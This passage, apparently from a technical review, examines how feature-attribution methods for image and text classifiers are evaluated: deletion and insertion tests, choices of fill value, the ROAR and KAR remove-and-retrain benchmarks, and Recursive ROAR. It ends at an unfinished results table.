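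The same article discusses several alternative baselines for Integrated Gradients, and their faults carry over to removal tests. Replacing every value with the one furthest from it in the allowed range changes every pixel, but the result still contains a lot of information about the original. Blurring changes pixels on edges more than pixels that resemble their neighbours, so it favours fine detail. Random noise is sometimes close to the original value. Averaging over many random draws reduces this problem, but the experimenter has to choose the distribution.

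### Eleven fills on the same network

To find out how much the fill matters for deep networks, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored the same attribution maps with many different fills. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet validation images for the deletion scores. They used 11 fills:

| Kind of fill | What replaces the removed pixels |
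|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median, or a random colour |
| Noise | Values from a uniform or a normal distribution |
| Taken from the image | The image's own average colour, or pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area |
| Spectral | A version with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns scrambled |

The last row relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie).

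The comparison of methods and fills covered 14,000 attribution maps for ResNet50. The ranking of methods under deletion changed a lot with the fill, so an author could choose a fill that favours a particular method. The ranking under insertion was much more stable. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 maps, the deletion ranking was just as unstable as on ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable.

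A stable ranking is useful only if it reflects the quality of the maps, and Picard and colleagues doubt that the insertion ranking does. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data, using the distance to its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They then identified the steps that supply 80% of each score. The insertion steps fell mostly on out-of-distribution images, while the deletion steps were fewer and mostly close to the original photograph. The paper describes this as 80% of the insertion score coming from out-of-distribution images, but Picard and colleagues chose the 80% cutoff themselves, and their finding is where the steps that make up that share fall.

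Picard and colleagues suggest that, almost regardless of the fill, insertion gives the best scores to the methods that take the network out of the unfamiliar region in the fewest steps. That would explain why the ranking is stable, and it would also mean that insertion mainly measures how the network handles unfamiliar images.

Their result for deletion is less reassuring than it looks, because the share of the area that comes from the first, familiar images can't show whether lost evidence or damage caused the output to fall. The deletion score adds up the outputs that remain, so images on which the output has collapsed contribute little to it, whatever the cause. If the first few black patches confused the network without removing any evidence, most of the area would still come from those first images.

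Combining the insertion and deletion scores did not remove the dependence on the fill either. Blücher and colleagues proposed Symmetric Relevance Gain, the insertion score minus the deletion score, and found that it gave more consistent rankings across fills. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 attribution methods and 10 fills and found it as unstable as the separate scores. They attribute the earlier result to a narrower set of fills that left out those that remove the most information. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues also note in *BEE* that researchers have not agreed on which fill or metric to use.

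### What the linear proofs establish

*Back to the Baseline* also sets out to prove that the best method depends on the fill, using a linear model. In its definition, the deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each removal, and lower is better. Let $u_1, \ldots, u_d$ be the order in which the experimenter removes the $d$ inputs. With a fill value of zero, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(i)}\big) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d-i+1)\, w_{u_i} x_{u_i}$$

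For a linear model, earlier removals count more toward the deletion score because they affect every later step. The score is therefore lowest when inputs are removed in decreasing order of $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, RISE and occlusion (covering one input at a time) all rank the inputs in this order, so all four are optimal by this score.

The second proposition concerns a fill that adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each removed input. According to the paper, the best methods are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which for a linear model both return the weights. But noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so on average it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The expected score is

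$$d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (d-i+1)\, w_{u_i}$$

This is lowest when the features with the smallest weights come first, the reverse of the gradient's order. In the two-feature example, adding the noise to $a$ raises the output from 1.3 to 2.8 on average, and adding it to $b$ raises it only to 1.8. The ranking that starts with $b$ therefore gets the better deletion score, although $a$ has three times the weight.

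The mistake is a sign error. The paper's proof for the zero fill omits the minus sign in front of the sum but still reaches the right conclusion. The proof for noise then draws the same conclusion about a sum that is actually positive. The proposition would hold if the noise had a negative average, and all orders would tie if the average were zero.

The proposition also differs from the experiments in that it adds noise to each pixel, while the experiments replace the pixel with uniform noise. For a linear model, the best order under replacement is given by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that uniform noise favours gradients. There is still no neutral fill, because the best ranking changes with the fill, as the two-feature example shows without any noise.

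### Removing information without producing a strange image

Picard and colleagues conclude that a good fill should remove as much information as possible while keeping the image familiar to the network. They measured information removal by how far the network's pre-softmax class scores fell as the fill replaced more of the image, and familiarity by the nearest-neighbour distance. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also made the image less familiar to the network.

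Part of this trade-off may come from how it was measured. Class scores can fall because a fill removes information or because it confuses the network. A fill that confuses the network enough to lower its scores will therefore be counted both as removing information and as unfamiliar.

There is separate evidence that some common fills influence a network's prediction on their own. ResNet50 assigned a high probability to one class when given images that contained only certain fills. An image that looks blank to a person can therefore still push the network towards an answer, which affects the start of every insertion curve and the end of every deletion curve, where the image is all fill.

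Generative models, which can paint a plausible patch into a hole, seem to offer a way around the trade-off. Covert and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want such patches. If $x_S$ are the inputs that remain, they argue that the output without the others should be the average over the values the others could take, given the ones that remain:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

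They argue that only this way of averaging out the removed inputs is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and they prove that several simpler fills approximate it.

Picard and colleagues object that a realistic patch can put back the evidence that the experimenter meant to remove. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow in the photograph, so a faithful map marks the snow. When the experimenter removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, based on the dog and the snow still around it, and the classifier's output hardly changes. If the experimenter removes the dog instead, the model may fill the gap with snow and strengthen the evidence. They also show that a generative model reconstructed nearly the same picture under two very different masks, one made of random pixels and the other more structured, so the two would get similar deletion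 scores.

These positions conflict because they concern different questions. Averaging over plausible values measures what the removed pixels add to the information in the rest of the image. If the dog already implies snow, the snow adds little. A removal test, however, is meant to find out which pixels the network relied on, and this network relied on the snow, so the objection of Picard and colleagues is convincing for such a test.

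Their own fill comes from the network under test and is the same for every photograph. They search for an image $x^*$ that brings the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi^*}\big)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a description in wave patterns back into an image. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. The magnitudes $r$ stay fixed at the dataset average, which gives the result roughly the texture of a photograph. If the activations reach zero, the class scores depend only on the constants in the last layer, not on the image. Picard and colleagues made such fills for nine networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fills looked very different, so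 an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

The new fill removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training images. Its advantage comes partly from its design, because the search minimises activations and small activations tend to produce low class scores. Picard and colleagues note that if the activations were exactly zero, the distance to the nearest training image could be no larger than the norm of the smallest activation vector in the training set. They add that the search is not guaranteed to find the best image. During a deletion test, the network sees patches of this fill next to parts of a photograph, and the search does nothing to make those mixtures look natural. The paper does not show that the fill makes the ranking of attribution methods more stable or more correct.

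Other researchers have tried noisy linear imputation, which fills each gap from the neighbouring pixels, or have trained models on masked inputs so that gaps are no longer outside the training distribution.

### Removing the least important pixels first

The order of removal can also limit the damage. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) ran the usual test on VGG-16 with ImageNet images, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with black. Several attribution methods changed the output about as much as random removal did. Their explanation was that random removal creates many scattered artefacts, which easily confuse the network. A large change in output therefore did not show whether a method had found important pixels or merely caused a lot of damage.

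They were evaluating a new method, FullGrad, which starts from an exact way of splitting a network's output. A network built from ReLUs adds a constant, called a bias, at each neuron. If $b$ stands for all the biases, then

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f(x;b)^{\mathsf T} x + \nabla_b f(x;b)^{\mathsf T} b$$

FullGrad's first term is gradient times input, summed over the pixels. The second gives each bias a share of the output. In a convolutional network, each layer's shares form grids, which FullGrad enlarges to the size of the image and adds to the map of the first term.

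Srinivas and Fleuret reversed the order of removal, using the following procedure:

1. Choose a percentage $k$ and replace the $k\%$ lowest-ranked pixels by black.
2. Record the output for the class in which the network was originally most confident.
3. Divide the change in this output by the original output and take the absolute value.
4. Plot the result against $k$. A lower curve is better.

If the lowest-ranked pixels are unimportant, removing them should change the output mainly through artefacts. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks lowest therefore barely changes the output, and artefacts can no longer improve the method's score. On the ImageNet validation images, removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than removing those ranked lowest by Grad-CAM, the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or a random order.

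Srinivas and Fleuret say the reversal only "partially decouples" artefacts from lost evidence. The black pixels still create edges, so a method scores better if it happens to remove pixels in a less disruptive pattern. The test also still can't measure the importance of pixels that were already black in the photograph, because blacking them out changes nothing.

The larger limitation is that the test checks whether a method can find unimportant pixels but reveals little about how well it orders the important ones. In the first section's toy model, with the score $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ and every pixel equal to 1, a ranking that wrongly puts the second pixel above the first gives the same results as the correct ranking until half the image is gone. Both remove the fourth pixel, which changes nothing, and then the third, which lowers the score from 9 to 8. Only the third removal separates them,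 leaving a score of 5 under the correct ranking and 3 under the wrong one. By then three quarters of the image is blank, and in a real network the damage would be severe.

The results also depended on how Srinivas and Fleuret processed the maps. For the ImageNet test, FullGrad takes absolute values, so strong evidence against a class ranks as high as strong evidence for it. A version without absolute values did much better on the task of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, where the sign matters, but it did worse on the least-relevant-first test. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing to suit the metric that matters for the application. A ranking of methods by this test therefore applies only to the versions tested.

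They tested the top of the ranking by removing the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and training a new network on the damaged images.

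## Remove and retrain: the procedure and the 2019 results

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image in a dataset, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the rankings are good, the new network should have little left to learn from. Because this network is trained on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer unlike its training data, so there is no need to find a fill value that leaves the original network undisturbed.

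Recursive feature elimination, an older technique for choosing variables, also alternates between removing inputs and retraining, but it does so to find a good ranking. Hooker and colleagues point out that it isn't feasible for images, because it would require retraining after removing each pixel. ROAR evaluates an existing ranking and retrains at only a few levels of pixel removal.

### The procedure

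1. Train a network on the intact images and save it.
2. With the saved network, compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
3. Rank the pixels of each image from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the dataset's mean value for each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
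5. Train a new network of the same design on each damaged training set, starting from random weights.
6. Measure its accuracy on the test images, damaged in the same way.
7. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies, because two training runs never give quite the same network.
8. Do all of this again with the two control rankings, the random order and the Sobel edge filter.

*Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), an early workshop version of the work, also reports that the mean colour came from a sample of 2,000 images and that each map explained the pre-softmax score of the class the saved network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right.

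If $A_m(t)$ is the average accuracy after removing the top share $t$ of pixels according to method $m$, then lower values are better, and the method beats chance at that share when

$$A_m(t) < A_{\text{random}}(t)$$

A deletion curve tracks one class score on one image, whereas $A_m(t)$ is computed over a whole test set. ROAR therefore evaluates an attribution method as a whole and can't show whether a particular map is right. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes what ROAR measures as the average informativeness of the features a method selects.

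The new network has to start from random weights so that it can learn to treat the fill value as uninformative. Hooker and colleagues argue that a mean-coloured pixel is uninformative only if its value is independent of the class and the network has had the chance to learn this. The original network fails the second condition because it was trained only on intact images. The first condition covers the colour of the replaced pixels but not their positions, which can still differ from class to class.

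According to Hooker and colleagues, if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

### A test with a known answer

Before using photographs, Hooker and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features and a hidden random number $z$. The label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The features are

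$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

Here $a$ and $d$ are lists of 16 numbers, drawn once and fixed. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on $z$. The random number $\eta$ is new for each example, and multiplying it by $d$ adds noise to all 16 features. The last term adds a little more noise.

They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in three orders: the true order of importance, a random order, and the true order reversed. The reversed order is the worst possible ranking because it removes the 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, first. A good test should show no loss of accuracy until all 12 are gone, which is what ROAR showed. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly from the start, so a test on the original model would have made the worst ranking look fairly good.

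The reason for that fall affects what the experiment validates. A smaller version with three features shows the mechanism:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

The third feature, $x_3$, contains no information about $z$, but a model can use it to cancel the noise in $x_1$, because $x_1 - x_3 = z$. The combination $2x_1 - x_2$ also equals $z$. If each feature has a little independent noise, a least-squares fit uses $x_1 - x_3$ because the smaller weights amplify that noise less.

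Replacing $x_3$ with its mean, zero, changes the original model's output to $z + \eta$ and lowers its accuracy from nearly 100% to about 75%. A retrained model uses $2x_1 - x_2$ instead and loses almost no accuracy. ROAR would therefore rate $x_3$ as unimportant, although the original model relied on it as much as on $x_1$.

The 16-feature data work the same way. The shared noise $\eta$ is roughly ten times as strong as the signal, so a least-squares model can lower its error by using the 12 uninformative features to cancel it. Because the model is linear, the fall without retraining must come from losing features it was using, not from the inputs being unfamiliar. The experiment supports using ROAR to find which features hold information that a newly trained model can use, but the test without retraining was better at showing which features the original model relied on.

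### The scale of the experiments

The main experiments used ResNet-50 both to produce the maps and to retrain, on three collections of photographs:

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Test images | Accuracy on intact images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 76.68% |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 75,750 | 25,250 | 84.54% |
| Birdsnap | Bird species | 47,386 | 2,443 | 66.65% |

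Hooker and colleagues started from three base methods: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image and 25 steps, and Guided Backprop. They applied SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to each, using 15 noisy copies of every image, and also tested squared versions of the base methods without noise. They count 18 rankings. Using each ranking on three datasets at five shares of pixels, once to remove the top pixels and once to keep them instead, gives 540 damaged datasets, and five training runs on each make 2,700 runs.

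A third of those runs were on ImageNet, at 32,000 training steps each. That much computation explains why the 2019 study tested only a narrow range of methods. Hooker and colleagues chose the methods partly because open code was available, and they warn that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop should not be taken as representative of other methods of their kind.

### Random removal, with and without retraining

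When Hooker and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, without using any attribution method, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, but the original network could not use it. Accuracy fell by 76.18 percentage points without retraining and by only 13.15 with it, so retraining on images with pixels removed eliminated about 83% of the fall. This percentage does not exactly measure how much the artefacts affected the original network, because the retrained network is a different one. Still, it strongly suggests that the fall in an ordinary deletion test is not mainly due to lost information.

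The workshop version reports that a retrained network still classified 45.40% of the images correctly even after 99% of the pixels were removed, leaving roughly 500 in a 224 by 224 photograph. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so a small random sample preserves much of the picture.

Removing the pixels that the attribution methods ranked highest also lowered accuracy steeply when the network was not retrained, so the methods would have appeared to work on the usual deletion test. Hooker and colleagues compare this with the reversed ranking in the artificial data, which also looked effective until they retrained the network.

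### The base methods against the controls

The next table gives the accuracy of the networks retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed. A good ranking produces low accuracy.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
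| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three base methods did worse than both controls on every dataset. The gap was large on Birdsnap, where a network trained on the pixels that the gradient ranked lowest recognised 56% of the birds, while one trained on a random sample of the same size recognised only 38%. The edge filter also did worse than the random order, so the random order was the harder control to beat here.

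The base methods give similar results, even though they work very differently. On ImageNet, the best and worst differ by less than four points at 90% removal. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues saw this as its main weakness, because a benchmark that can't separate most of the methods it tests is of limited use for choosing between them. Another reviewer answered that one analysis doesn't have to distinguish every method.

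Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods did worse than random on all datasets and at all five shares of pixels removed, but their supplementary table contains an exception. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backprop beat the random order on all three datasets by producing lower accuracy after retraining: 72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet, 80.06% against 80.66% on Food-101, and 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap.

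The differences are small, the largest being about 40 of Birdsnap's 2,443 test photographs, but all three favor Guided Backprop. They also concern the pixels it ranks highest, which are the ones a person notices in a heatmap. Averaging Guided Backprop over noise with SmoothGrad extended the advantage, and the combination beat the random order at both 10% and 30% removal on every dataset. The claim that the base methods are no better than chance is best supported when a large share of the pixels is removed.

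### What averaging over noise changed

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else, whichever base method they wrapped. On ImageNet, removing half the pixels lowered accuracy to 41.55% with SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients, compared with 69.13% when the pixels were removed in random order. The best base method depended on the dataset. Gradients worked best on ImageNet and Food-101, while Guided Backprop worked best on Birdsnap, where it brought accuracy down to about 5% with either wrapper.

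Plain SmoothGrad worsened the pixel rankings from gradients and Integrated Gradients while taking 15 times as much computation. On Birdsnap, a network trained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad on gradients ranked lowest reached 65.02% accuracy, less than two points below the 66.65% of a network trained on intact photographs. SmoothGrad did improve Guided Backprop's rankings, lowering accuracy at 90% removal on Birdsnap from 59.76% to 47.71%.

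The agreement between the two successful variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, is easier to explain than their success. They differ only by the square of SmoothGrad, and Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the average gradient is much smaller than the average squared gradient. For those images, the two methods rank the pixels almost identically.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. The formulas don't require this, and the researchers left the reason to future research. Removing a solid block of pixels hides more than removing the same number of scattered ones, so some of the advantage may come from the shape of the removed region rather than from identifying more accurately which pixels the network uses.

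### The sign of the scores

The way the experimenters ranked the pixels partly explains how a method with access to the network can do worse than chance. They kept the signs of the scores, so a pixel with a large negative score went to the bottom of the ranking, below pixels with a score of zero.

Suppose ten pixels have the gradients 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. The class score is most sensitive to the first and the last. Removing 90% of the pixels in signed order, from the highest gradient to the lowest, leaves the pixel at −5. Removing 90% by magnitude, largest first, leaves a pixel at 1 or −1. When most pixels are removed, a signed ranking therefore leaves some of the most influential ones in place, whereas a random order would usually remove them.

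Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of the sign by squaring the scores before ranking. Squaring puts the pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. The workshop version gives the accuracies on ImageNet for gradients at 90% removal, averaged over three training runs:

| | One map | Average of noisy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 67.76 | 70.29 |
| Squared scores | 62.31 | 10.79 |

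The random order scored 63.71 in that version. Squaring alone moved the gradient from about four points worse than random to slightly better. The supplement to the final paper reports the same for all three base methods, with Guided Backprop gaining the most, 8.43 points at 90% removal. If that figure refers to ImageNet, squared Guided Backprop scored about 62%, again slightly better than the random order.

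The "no better than random" result therefore applies only to signed rankings. Ranking pixels by the size of their gradient does better than chance, but only slightly. Hooker and colleagues similarly suggest that the size of a score may be a far better indicator of importance than its sign, and that negative scores may matter as much as positive ones.

The table also shows that neither squaring nor averaging alone explains the success of SmoothGrad-Squared. Squaring one map gained about five points and averaging signed maps lost two or three, but squaring the maps and then averaging them gained 57. A plausible explanation is that a single gradient map is very noisy, so its magnitudes are a poor guide to the region that matters. Averaging signed maps reduces the noise, but it also lets positive and negative values at the same pixel cancel. Squaring the maps first prevents this cancellation.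 This explanation fits the four numbers, but the experiments do not test it.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keep and retrain (KAR). They kept the highest-ranked pixels, replaced the rest with the mean colour, and retrained. A good ranking should lead to high accuracy in this test. KAR is to ROAR roughly what insertion is to deletion.

KAR separated the methods poorly. With half the pixels kept, the ImageNet accuracies of all the rankings, including the controls, lay between about 69% and 73%. With half removed, they ranged from 39% to over 72%. Much of the difference arises because a network can reach 63.6% from a random tenth of the pixels and 69% from a random half, so even an excellent ranking can add only a few points before it reaches the accuracy on intact images. Hooker and colleagues concluded that destroying a network's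 performance is harder for a ranking than preserving it, and is the better benchmark.

The KAR results are more useful for another purpose, because they allow a check on the explanation by sign. Removing the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom 10%. The supplementary table therefore shows how much a network can learn from either end of each ranking, here for ImageNet:

| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Bottom 10% kept |
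|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |

For the random order, the two columns are the same experiment done twice, and they agree to within 0.1 points. For the three base methods, a new network learns more from either end of the ranking than from a random sample, and the two ends are nearly equally useful. Signed scores would produce this pattern if large positive and large negative values both marked informative pixels. The pattern is even clearer on Birdsnap, where a network reached 57.51% from the top tenth of the gradient ranking and 56.08% from the bottom tenth, against about 38% from a random tenth.

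The base methods therefore did find informative pixels, provided that the network was not partly using the positions of the remaining pixels to identify the class. They did worse than a random ranking in the removal test because the lowest-ranked pixels, which stayed in the image, were equally informative. The edge filter shows the same symmetry, so its scores may have kept their signs too. If so, it was a weaker control than an edge filter ranked by strength would have been.

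The tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranks lowest is nearly worthless for training, as one would expect from a ranking by magnitude. But on ImageNet its top tenth is no better than a random tenth, and a network learned more from the top tenth of any base method. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to gradients did better than random when keeping pixels, with 55.32% accuracy, but plain SmoothGrad, one of the worst methods in the removal test, reached 64.64%.

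ROAR and KAR can thus rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders. Hooker and colleagues prefer ROAR because it spreads the methods further apart, but a wide spread doesn't show that the order is right. A method does well in KAR if the pixels it picks together give a good summary of the image, as scattered pixels do, and it does well in ROAR if the pixels it leaves behind contain nothing useful. A method that marks every part of the object and little else will therefore do well in ROAR but may do badly in KAR, because a tenth of the pixels, all packed into one part of the object, is a poor summary.

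### An independent run on CIFAR-10

None of the methods in the 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues produces coarse maps. Two of the paper's reviewers asked for a test of Grad-CAM or a similar method. One expected a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells to avoid the pixel-level noise of the other methods. The second worried that ROAR might be biased towards a particular style of map.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues soon ran such a test in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). They applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, using ResNet-8, a small network with three residual blocks. They compared eight methods, removing the same five shares of pixels as the original study, and retrained three times for each combination, for a total of 120 training runs. They repeated the comparison on Birdsnap with ResNet-50 but considered ImageNet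 too computationally demanding.

Two of the eight methods were their own. PruneGrad first simplifies the network for the image in question. It estimates how much each neuron $i$ contributes to the output $f$ by

$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\, n_i \right|$$

where $n_i$ is the neuron's activation. It then switches off the neurons with the lowest values and takes the input gradient of what remains. PruneGrad-Mid computes the gradient at an intermediate layer instead, adds up its absolute values across the layer's channels, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image, much as Grad-CAM does.

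The base methods again did poorly. After Khakzar and colleagues removed the half of the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, the main object remained recognisable and the retrained network could still classify it. Guided Backprop and its stricter variant RectGrad mostly marked edges and also left the object recognisable. These results, from a much smaller network and much smaller images, agree with those of the 2019 paper.

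Grad-CAM and the two pruning methods, PruneGrad and PruneGrad-Mid, did far better on both datasets. Their masks completely covered the object's main features. This is strong evidence for Grad-CAM, because Khakzar and colleagues had no interest in favoring it, but weaker evidence for the pruning methods they were proposing.

They also used ROAR to compare different settings of one method, PruneGrad. Without pruning, the pixels it marked were of little importance by this test. The result improved as they pruned more neurons, then got worse when they pruned 95%, because this removed neurons that the prediction depended on. All the settings start from the same network and use the same kind of gradient, so there are fewer possible explanations for a difference in results than when comparing unrelated methods.

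The scores of the three best methods are relevant to the reviewers' worry. PruneGrad gives finer detail than Grad-CAM but scored worse, while PruneGrad-Mid, which applies the same pruning but produces smoother maps, scored better than Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the grainy PruneGrad masks have gaps that leave parts of each feature visible to the retrained network. Masks enlarged from a coarse grid do not have these gaps.

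## Redundant pixels, and a retrained model that is not the one explained

Retraining removes much of the error that unfamiliar images introduce into a deletion test, so Sarpong and Commey call ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria". But the retrained network can make up for a removed pixel by learning from another with the same information, and it is not the network that the attribution map describes.

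### Two copies of the same pixel

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and each image has three pixels. The first two are identical copies, 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the third is noise. A network trained on these images happens to use only the first copy, so a faithful map gives that copy all the credit and scores the other two pixels at zero. Removing a pixel sets it to 0. The table shows the best accuracy a retrained network can reach.

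| Removal order | One pixel removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, second copy, noise | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| First copy, noise, second copy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Noise, first copy, second copy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random for each image | 100% | 83% | 50% |

With retraining, accuracy stays at 100% until both copies are removed. The first two orders are equally faithful, because the map gives the second copy and the noise the same score and the orders differ only in how the program breaks that tie. Yet their accuracies differ by 50 points after two removals. The third order is wrong but gives the same accuracies as the second. Without retraining, accuracy would fall to 50% as soon as the first copy was removed, which is the right answer for this network.

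Hooker and colleagues knew that accuracy might not fall until a whole set of redundant features had been removed, so they measured it at many levels of removal and looked for a sharp fall, like the one in the first row. But more levels don't help with the second and third rows, because those match at every level. In photographs, the fall is also likely to be gradual, because the results for random removal showed that the redundancy is spread over the whole image.

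They make an exception for models such as decision stumps, very simple classifiers that ignore some of their inputs. If the label is "A or D" and the features are redundant, a random ranking can appear better than the best possible one. In the table, accuracy after two removals is 83% with the random order and 100% with the second order, even though the second order is faithful.

Hooker and colleagues suggest recomputing the importance scores after each retraining. For models that explicitly select features, they suggest masking the ignored inputs before retraining so that the new model can't use them. They consider recomputation unnecessary for deep networks, which allow every input to contribute, and their experiments were too large for it.

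Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that standard learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained model uses all the relevant features, even when it could. If it leaves some unused, a network retrained without the top-ranked pixels can learn from those features instead, which makes the attribution map look worse than it is. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain, although Hooker and colleagues had found this test too weak at separating methods.

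In the three-pixel example, keeping only the top pixel gives 100% accuracy for the faithful map, however the tie is broken, and 50% for a map that ranks the noise first. But a map that ranks the unused second copy first also gets 100%. Keeping pixels therefore solves the problem of leftover copies but doesn't show which copy the original network used.

### Recomputing the ranking after each removal

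Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, took up the idea of recomputing importance and applied it to neural networks that classify text. They call the procedure Recursive ROAR:

1. Train a model and compute an importance score for every token (a word or part of a word) in every text.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text by a mask symbol, which keeps the length of the text the same.
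3. Train the model again on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Use the new model to compute new scores for the tokens that remain.
5. Mask another 10%, keep the earlier masks, and repeat until nothing is left.
6. Compare the resulting curve with one from masking tokens at random.

In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", ordinary ROAR might mask "great" and then "movie", because a model that relied on "great" could classify the review without "liked". Once "great" is masked, a retrained model has to rely on other words, so a faithful method applied to that model should rank "liked" highly. In the three-pixel example, the second copy likewise ranks highest once the first is removed.

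Madsen and colleagues tested Recursive ROAR on the 16-feature artificial data from the original ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues had removed features in orders fixed in advance, which avoids the redundancy problem. When Madsen and colleagues instead ranked features by the weights of a linear model, ordinary ROAR did worse than the true order, while Recursive ROAR matched it. The true order lists the features that hold information about the label, so the match shows that recomputation finds the redundant information. It doesn't show that recomputation recovers what a particular model used.

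Only removing one token at a time would be sure to clear all the redundancy, but that requires too much retraining. As a check, the researchers did this for the first ten tokens. On one question-answering dataset, removing ten tokens one at a time, chosen by gradient score, lowered the performance of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to 30%, while removing about 30 in one step had left it at 65%.

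### Results on eight text datasets

The main experiments used RoBERTa and a smaller recurrent network (LSTM) with an attention layer. The datasets contain film reviews (SST and IMDB), long health records (Diabetes and Anemia), sentence pairs (SNLI), and artificial stories with questions that can be answered from one, two or three sentences of the story (bAbI-1 to bAbI-3). The researchers tested gradients, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and, for the LSTM only, attention.

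They summarise each curve by the relative area between curves (RACU). If $r_i$ is the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance with the method's ranking, $b_i$ the performance with random masking and $b_I$ the performance with everything masked, then

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

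The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, and the denominator is the area a method would get if performance collapsed immediately. Both areas include a factor of one half, which cancels. A score of zero means the method is no better than random. The next table gives RACU in per cent and omits input times gradient.

| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
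|---|---|---|---|---|---|
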